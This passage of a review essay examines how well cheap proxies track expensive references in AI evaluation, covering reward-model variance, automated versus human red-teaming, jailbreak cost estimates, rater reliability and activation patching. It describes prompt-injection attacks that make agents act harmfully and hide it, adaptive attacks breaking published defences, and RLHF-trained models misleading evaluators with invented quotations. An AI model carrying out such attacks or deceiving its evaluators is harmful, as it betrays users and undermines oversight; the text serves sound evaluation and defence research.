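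Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B was often right for the wrong reasons, for example choosing a kind answer because it had bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reward models' explanations for their choices with reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a faulty explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across all the reward models they trained with, accuracy correlated with the policy's performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 when a choice counted as correct only if its explanation was also sound.

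Much of this contrast comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, Lai and colleagues' figures for the six remaining policies give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. So accuracy was a decent guide among the reward models that worked, but it didn't predict RRM-32B's failure. Checking the explanations did predict it, but one failure is too little evidence to rely on that check.

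### How a perfectly accurate reward model can fail

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy is not enough for reinforcement learning, because a reward model also has to give clearly different scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. They measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt.

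The reason lies in how the algorithms work. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each possible output, and a higher number makes that output more likely. Each training step changes the number in proportion to

probability of the output × (its score − the average score).

If all likely outputs have nearly the same score, the second factor is close to zero for each of them, so the policy hardly changes, even if the scores are in exactly the right order.

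Suppose a policy has three equally likely outputs, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model ranks all three correctly but gives them almost the same score. Another ranks the middle output below the worst one but gives the best output by far the highest score.

| | True reward | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the worst output | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Score of the middle output | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
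| Score of the best output | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.167 | 0.00007 | 0.162 |
| Average true reward after one step (0.500 before) | 0.555 | 0.501 | 0.547 |

After one step of the same size, the less accurate model has raised the average true reward about 40 times as much as the accurate one. With enough steps, both would lead the policy to the best output. But developers usually train for only a few passes through the prompts, and most add a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. With a penalty of 0.05 (the coefficient in *RewardBench 2*'s main PPO runs), the accurate model could not raise the average true reward above 0.57, however long training lasted, while the less accurate model would raise it to almost 1.

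Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. To raise the expected reward by a given amount, training needs time at least proportional to *V*^(−1/3), where *V* is the average reward variance at the start. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore multiplies this lower bound by ten. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer. This helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better.

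The second model's mistake is also harmless in this example. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that such mistakes can even speed up training. If the middle output starts with a probability of 50% and the best with 1%, training on the true rewards initially pushes up the middle output about 16 times as hard as the best one. In such cases the policy can get stuck on mediocre answers for a long time, and a reward model that wrongly gives them a low score avoids this. The paper proposes a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, as in the example. This measure usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, but its correlations with those results also stayed below 0.4.

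To test their theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs, some with answers from the initial policy (Pythia-2.8B) and the rest with answers from other models. They made a sixth by taking the true reward, which was itself a reward model, and shrinking the differences between its scores without changing the ranking of answers.

| Training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
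|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Sixth model (shrunken true reward) | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The perfectly accurate sixth model did worse than less accurate ones. In the first few passes, training on some of the proxies worked better than training on the true reward, but this advantage disappeared with longer training.

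This proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can be a bad choice, but it doesn't prove that low variance is a common problem. Razin and colleagues built the sixth model to have perfect accuracy and low variance, and including it lowers the correlations for accuracy. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the other five models in the same order, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

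High reward variance alone doesn't make a reward model train a better policy either. In a second experiment, the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed between policies.

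### Does normalising the scores solve the problem?

In the example with three outputs, the accurate reward model does train a better model when each reward model's scores are divided by their standard deviation. This makes its score differences as large as the other's, and its first training step then raises the true reward about 23% more. GRPO does this scaling automatically. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that multiplying all scores by a positive number or adding a constant then changes nothing.

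But normalising also magnifies meaningless differences. If seven of eight answers have the same score and the eighth is slightly ahead, GRPO gives the eighth a value of 2.47 and the others −0.35, whether the lead is 0.001 or 1. If each score in the example had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the accurate model would score the worst output above the best about a quarter of the time, and GRPO would turn this mistake into a full-sized update in the wrong direction. The less accurate model's lead of 0.8 is too large for errors of this size to reverse.

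*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under this kind of normalisation, the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results when the rewards were noisy and closely spaced, and made little difference when they were exact.

Normalising all scores by a single factor avoids this but solves less of the problem. Razin and colleagues had already put their reward models on a common scale, and the table shows the variances that remained. A single factor can't help when the policy's answers to one prompt all score about the same while its answers to other prompts vary widely. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues also multiplied all the rewards by a constant, which did not change the trends.

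So normalisation helps if small score differences are reliable. That was true of the sixth model by design, but it is doubtful for reward models that rank only 60–75% of pairs correctly.

### Accuracy on whose answers?

A benchmark usually contains answers from many models, but a reward model used to train a policy scores only that policy's answers, which may be much harder to tell apart. When a pair has one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, a reward model can often choose correctly by recognising the strong model's style. Frick and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which they had selected partly for its RewardBench results, chose the correct answer only 56% of the time.

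Of the five ordinary reward models in Razin and colleagues' table, the one with the highest accuracy on other models' answers (76.2%) had the lowest accuracy on the policy's (58.7%), and the reverse was also true. A developer who chose by the first figure would have picked the worst reward model for this policy. Razin and colleagues found that training with reward models of this kind produced poor policies and tended to raise the reward model's score at the expense of the true reward.

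Wen and colleagues, in contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on the policy's own answers. The two results are probably compatible. Wen and colleagues' reward models all learned from the same answers and differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong, so a model that was worse on one set of answers was probably worse on others too. Razin and colleagues' reward models learned from different answers, as reward models from different developers usually do. *RewardBench 2*'s problem with mismatched reward models fits this explanation.

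Testing on the policy's answers before training is still not enough, because the answers change during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B using a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and compared the rewards for all 25,600 answers in each run with an answer key that was not given to the judge. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, and the judge's reward was higher for a random correct answer than for a random incorrect one about 96% of the time. This is direct evidence that a reward stayed accurate while the policy changed, at least over a short run. Without an answer key, researchers would have to collect new human judgments of the policy's answers during training.

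## Do automated attacks find what expert attackers find?

Automated attackers now break many of the systems researchers test them on, and in some tests they succeed more often than human participants. No study so far shows that they find everything skilled people find. Published comparisons differ on which is better, largely because they count successes differently.

### What a failed attack shows

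A judge or a reward model can score too high or too low, but testing with an attacker can only underestimate a model's weaknesses, provided that the scoring is correct. Each confirmed attack proves a weakness, and a better attacker or a longer search might have succeeded where this one failed. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, and that bound depends on how hard the testers tried.

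Even for a single attacker, a long run of failures doesn't rule out success with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 1,000 failures testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The calculation applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried.

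A large competition in late 2025 shows how much effort matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a code editor. They used *indirect prompt injections*, instructions placed in material the agent reads and meant to make it act against its user's wishes. About 272,000 attempts on 13 models produced 8,648 successes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

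At a success rate of 0.5%, a tester who made 100 independent attempts on Opus 4.5 would have had a 61% chance of finding no successful attack. Yet participants as a group broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so more attempts would probably have produced more successes.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive search

The test that takes the least work replays a fixed set of known attacks. It is easy to repeat and exposes every model to the same attacks, but the result depends on where the attacks came from. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5, so a test set built from them would have given Opus 4.5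 a perfect score.

An adaptive search proposes an attack, observes how the defended model responds, and revises the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive methods. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks exceeded 90% against most of them. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had merely fooled the scorer.

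The next table shows some of their prompt injection results, given as the share of test cases in which an attack succeeded. The search could query the defended model up to 800 times per case. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt, MELON runs the model a second time to check its actions, and the other four defences are filters.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
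|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it can't show whether any defence helps. The search succeeded in about half to four-fifths of cases. Successful searches were usually quick, taking a median of 13 to 110 queries depending on the model and defence. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

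These attacks still required a lot of human expertise. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, and they gave some of the attacking models a description of the defence from its original paper. "Automated" here means that a program carried out an attack method designed by experts.

### One search against hundreds of people

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They compared the participants with the search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one participant succeeded in every one.

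This comparison is between all participants' combined attempts and a single run of the search. If 50 people each had an independent 10% chance of breaking a given scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%, so a group of weak attackers can reach almost 100%. More runs might have helped the search too, because its results varied a lot from run to run. If every run had an independent 69% chance on each scenario, three runs would break 97% of them, but if the missed scenarios were too hard for the search, more runs would add little.

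Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios, and they did about as well as the search. The best broke 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search's 69%, and the other two did worse than the search. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the search's result runs from 51% to 83%, so the best participant's lead could easily be chance. The participants also had less information, because they were not told which defences they faced, whereas the search received the filters' confidence scores.

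The competition's results look very different if each submission is counted separately. Across the 30 combinations of model and defence reported in the paper, the median success rate per submission is about 3%. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports a similar contrast in an earlier competition, where 83.2% of the prompts that competitors formally submitted succeeded, compared with 7.7% of those they tried in a practice area.

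Success per attempt and success per scenario can also rank attackers differently. Suppose one attacker has a 5% chance of success on every attempt in every scenario, while another always succeeds on 5% of scenarios and never on the rest. Both succeed in 5% of attempts, but after 50 attempts on each scenario, the first will break about 92% of scenarios and the second only 5%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity, with compatible goals, conditions, definitions of success and rules for combining attempts. They liken some published comparisons to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

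### Users who chose to automate

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) favours automation. It analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site with challenges in attacking language models. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used any automation and 47.6% of those they attempted only by hand.

But users chose their own method, and people who can write an attack script are probably more skilled in other ways too. Suppose skilled users solve 80% of challenges and everyone else solves 45%, whichever method they use. If skilled users account for 70% of the automated cases and 7.5% of the manual ones, the success rates would be 69.5% and 47.6%, as in the study, even though automation has no effect.

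Persistence could have the same effect as skill. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to help sort the rest. Users who gave up after a few tries therefore tended to count as manual failures. Of the 347 "automated" cases, 187 also included manual sessions. Users solved 63% of these mixed cases and 77% of the purely automated ones.

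Automation was not better on every measure. On some challenges, successful users who worked by hand were about five times as fast as those who automated. Since people wrote and ran the scripts, Crucible compares people who had tools with people who didn't. This is some evidence that tools help attackers, but it can't show whether a program could replace an expert.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) makes a stronger case for automation. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model to attack other models, using as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting them and completing their original tasks.

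OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a replica of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with GPT-5.1 as the target and scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the test scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

OpenAI's 13% is probably an average success rate across human attackers, rather than the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), describes the comparison as between average success rates. In the original competition, the share of scenarios that at least one person broke was lowest for Opus 4.5, at 35%, so it must have been at least 35% for GPT-5.1. Nasr and colleagues instead pooled their human attackers, and each method favours the side that won the comparison in which it was used.

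The paper also reports that GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the human figure with a single attack that it could not test on the target first. An expert with many tries should do much better, so 13% is a low standard. GPT-5.1 also joined the competition late and received fewer attempts than most other models.

The rules may also have differed. In the competition, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. On the more robust models, more than half of the attacks that achieved the action failed the other criteria. OpenAI does not say on its page whether GPT-Red had to meet them.

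GPT-Red's 84% is strong evidence that GPT-5.1 was vulnerable, however the human figure is interpreted. GPT-Red also attacked a working agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack comes from the user, now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. This rate is again a lower bound, and it was measured with the attacker that the model trained against. Wallace and colleagues also replayed human attacks from the competition on GPT-5.6, and none worked. But those attacks are a fixed set written for older models, and GPT-5 Mini passed that kind of test perfectly before a search broke it in most cases.

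### New attacks and missed attacks

These studies measure success on tasks that the organisers designed. They don't measure coverage, the share of all weaknesses that an attacker finds, because nobody has a complete list of weaknesses. In the scenarios of Dziemian and colleagues, for example, the harmful action and the place for the attack were fixed in advance. Tests with fixed goals don't measure how well an attacker works out what could go wrong, which expert red-teamers often have to do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and getting models to produce prohibited content.

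There is less evidence on novelty than on success rates. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which predates GPT-Red, says that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search found, though they describe this as an impression. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack. Human participants in the late-2025 competition also found this class. They used it in almost 14,000 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

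Developers still pay human attackers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition ran again in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection, which makes the Beam model, and other developers are also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for prompt injections.

### The cost of breaking a model

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the attacks took, so some testers now estimate what a successful attack would cost. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) do this for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tested whether attackers could get models to help with attacks in five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber), using 72 harmful requests in each. They call an attack on a model a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a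 domain.

The researchers assembled 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together from the same blocks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average spend per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
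|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 | $102–206; biology above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 | $307–581; biology above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | above $14,200 |

The average spend is simply the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The estimate in the last column is for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and stops after finding it. It is roughly

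price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and one combination in 50 works. The attacker first tries each combination on 8 of 103 requests, and tries the other 95 only if the combination succeeds on at least half of those 8. If one combination in ten passes this screen, the attacker averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination. Finding a jailbreak then takes about 50 × 17.5 = 875 attempts and costs $44. Without the screen, it would take 5,150 attempts and cost $258. Timm and colleagues also raise the estimate if the successful combinations are near-duplicates, because a random search takes longer to find a tight cluster than the same number of scattered successes.

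When no combination works, they calculate a lower bound on the cost by assuming about three successes. The reasoning is the same as for repeated failures, since a search that averages three successes has a 5% chance of finding none. The bound applies to the average cost of a random search with this toolkit. A lucky attacker could spend much less, and so might one with a better method.

The $14,200 bound may also be too high. The report gives the same bound for an attacker who screens combinations and for one who doesn't, although screening lowers the other estimates by a factor of about 5 to 11. If screening helped as much against the strongest models, the bound would be about $1,300 to $3,100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still rank as the hardest to break, but the results would no longer support the report's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold.

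The results also depend on an automated scorer, which the researchers checked against 600 human labels. The scorer agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of responses, wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If these error rates applied evenly, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the scorer missed a third of successes, even a perfect attack would score only about 67%. This may be part of the reason random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. It can't be the whole reason, because ten of the expert's combinations reached 75% in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

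The check provides the least evidence about the most robust models. It included 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, predecessors of the two models that held up. Human labellers first marked five of the GPT-5.5 responses as successful attacks, all of which the scorer had missed. Reviewers then re-examined every case where the scorer and the labels disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and reclassified all five as failed attacks. That left no successful attacks on these models, so the scorer's miss rate on them couldn't be measured. Because the reviewers re-examined only disagreements, their changes could not lower the agreement rate, which rose from 86% to 89%.

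The expert found far more jailbreaks than random search did. A combination chosen by the expert was 12 times as likely to be universal as a random one on Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the success rates of expert and random combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten model-domain pairs (two models, five domains). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding different ones. Random search therefore seems good enough to show which models and domains are weak, though it greatly underestimates how easily an expert can break them. However, the test was unlikely to reveal a different kind of weakness, because the expert had to use the same building blocks as random search.

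FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The toolkit leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The UK AI Security Institute reported success with an automated attack of this kind in February 2026.

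## How good is the expensive reference itself?

All four references can be wrong, and their errors can make a good proxy look bad or a bad proxy look good. More measurements with the same reference solve only part of this problem.

### Noise, bias and the wrong question

*Random error* changes from one measurement to the next, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. *Systematic error* goes in the same direction every time, as when raters overrate long answers. Researchers can also measure the wrong thing, for example by asking which answer people like in order to learn which is true. Averaging many measurements removes only random error. Chehbouni and colleagues use the social-science terms, calling random error a problem of *reliability* and systematic error a problem of *validity*.

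The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that does not come from random error. Random errors that are independent of each other spread out both sets of scores without making them vary together, so they weaken the correlation between proxy and reference. The *attenuation formula*, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, gives the size of this effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of reference).

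The "true" correlation here is the one that would remain if researchers repeated both measurements until the random error averaged out.

Suppose an LLM judge has a reliability of 0.9, and its true correlation with human opinion is 0.95. Researchers validate it against one human rater per answer, and single raters have a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation is 0.95 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.64, so the researchers may well reject an excellent judge. If they average five raters per answer, the reliability of the human scores rises to 0.83, and the observed correlation for the same judge rises to 0.82.

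The proxy's own noise matters too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), LLM judges rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's own most common rating. Averaging several runs of the judge is a cheap way to reduce this noise.

The formula fails if the proxy and the reference share errors. Suppose people's ratings are the sum of an answer's quality and its length, which vary equally and independently. Here are three judges without any random error:

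| What the judge scores | Correlation with people's ratings | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Length only | 0.71 | 0 |
| Quality plus length | 1.00 | 0.71 |

A judge that shares the raters' bias toward long answers looks perfect, while a perfect judge of quality looks no better than one that only counts words. Hiring more raters does not help, because they all share this bias. Their agreement would also make the ratings appear highly reliable.

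*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a programming experiment. (The first author is a different Wen from the one who tested reward models with flipped labels.) The experiment used whether a program passed the two simplest of its tests as a proxy for people's verdicts on whether it was correct. This proxy had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, while actual correctness, based on the full set of tests, had a correlation of only 0.49. By the usual standard of agreement with people, the two simple tests were therefore better than the full set. Random error in people's verdicts explains only part of their disagreement with the full set. Two people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, so by the attenuation formula, even the average of unlimited raters would have had a correlation of only about 0.49/√0.63 =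 0.62 with correctness.

### Activation patching depends on its settings

Exact activation patching has almost no random error, since running the same patch again gives the same number. The main risk is measuring the wrong thing. Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured how much the results depend on the researchers' choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They ran models on a contrasting prompt and restored activations from the original prompt.

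Researchers can make the contrasting prompt by swapping key words for similar ones, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", or by adding random noise to the numbers that represent those words. Earlier work used noise and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on 145 pairs of factual prompts. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped words. Across their tests, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

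On the task with Anna and Tom (IOI), the two methods also picked out different attention heads in GPT-2 Small, and noise made one helpful head look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the answer direct 58% of their attention to the right name, but with noise they split it almost evenly between the two names. Swapping words avoids this, but the results depend on which words are swapped. With the second "Anna" changed, the experiments missed most of the three copying heads, while changing the first "Anna" and "Tom" revealed all three with almost every method.

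The output measure can also hide components. Two heads in GPT-2 Small lower the probability of the right name. After the word swap, this probability averages 3%, so restoring such a head can reduce it by at most 3 percentage points on average. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of 2.7 points. One of the two heads caused a drop of 2.2 points and went undetected. Measuring the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names, which can fall below zero, detected both heads.

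Patching components one at a time also misses what they do together. On the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda patched 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers at once, and the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. In Zhang and Wang's second-order analysis, patching two components together adds a term, *δ*ᵢᵀ*H*ᵢⱼ*δ*ⱼ, that is absent when either is patched alone. With *n* components, the number of such terms grows with *n*², so patching every component singly measures each one's separate effect but omits these interactions.

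The direction of an activation patch changes what the result means. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring an original activation tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, while replacing it tests whether the component is necessary. If either of two heads can supply the answer on its own, restoring one head's activation brings the answer back, but replacing only one head's activation changes nothing.

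Agreement with attribution patching reveals none of these problems, because the estimate uses the same prompts, output measure and direction as the reference. If noise makes a helpful head look harmful in the reference, an estimate that matches the reference perfectly will also make that head look harmful.

### When several labels are defensible

Human raters make mistakes, but they also disagree because some questions have more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *forced choice*, where a rater picks one label, from a *response set*, where the rater marks every label they consider reasonable.

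Suppose ten people rate a sarcastic comment, and eight choose "not toxic". Perhaps eight are sure it is harmless and two are sure it is toxic. Or perhaps all ten think both labels are defensible, and eight happened to pick the milder one. Both cases produce the same vote count and therefore the same majority label. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't recover which labels raters consider reasonable from forced choices, even if raters never make mistakes, unless raters can also choose "both are reasonable".

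Forcing raters to choose a single label can make a good judge look bad. Suppose half the comments are ambiguous, and people choose "not toxic" for these while the judge chooses "toxic". If they agree on everything else, their forced choices match on only 50% of comments, even though they would have marked the same set of labels as reasonable for every comment.

Guerdan and colleagues compared five LLM judges on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels. Raters had to choose a single label, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. When they assumed 30%, the usual agreement measure selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, which made the same allow-or-block decision as the raters on 55% of comments. The best judge, Mistral Small, did so on 84%. This gap is the basis for the paper's headline result that standard validation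 can select a judge that performs 34% worse than the best one.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share. Raising it from 0 to 40% raises Mistral Small's agreement with the raters' decisions from 6% to 100%. This would happen if Mistral Small flagged almost every comment and the assumed share rose until every comment counted as toxic. The comparison shows that the choice of labels can reverse a ranking of judges, but it doesn't show that Mistral Small is a good judge of toxicity. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, uses a broader set of 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models and reports a gap of up to 31%.

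Adding an option for ambiguous items is sound advice in any case. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with that option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

### Preferences that reward the wrong thing

People's choices between answers may be a weaker reference for reward models than they look. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online annotators choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. In 91% of these trials, the annotators did not object, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. This suggests that many choices don't reflect a firm opinion. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because an ordinary annotation platform would have recorded the original choice. The annotators also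 agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, not much more than guessing would give.

Firm preferences can also be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic preference data, in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

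Persuasive wrong answers are harder to notice than flattery. Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes them more common. They used two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, and programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using three rewards. People then evaluated answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer about a passage, while 10 students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

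| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages; model of earlier evaluators' verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages; model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs; two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

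(The last column covers only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.)

Training hardly improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved more of their answers. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The trained models invented quotations and statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so their mistakes didn't come from less effort.

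*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later cast doubt on the cause. They found in the code that passages were cut to fewer than 500 tokens during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour answers that sounded right. In their re-run of the original set-up, the trained models answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, either always A or always B.

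Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training from the second row with complete passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model learned so little, while the change of model or prompt may explain part of the difference in behaviour. They did not retrain on the other two rewards or repeat the human evaluation. The set-up also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

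These flaws greatly weaken the claim that normal training on human feedback produces misleading models. But the human evaluators were still unreliable, since they approved over 40% of the wrong answers even before training, despite having the passages in front of them. Three minutes is too little time to check a claim about a passage of that length, and many preference datasets come from people who spend less.

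### Expert red teams

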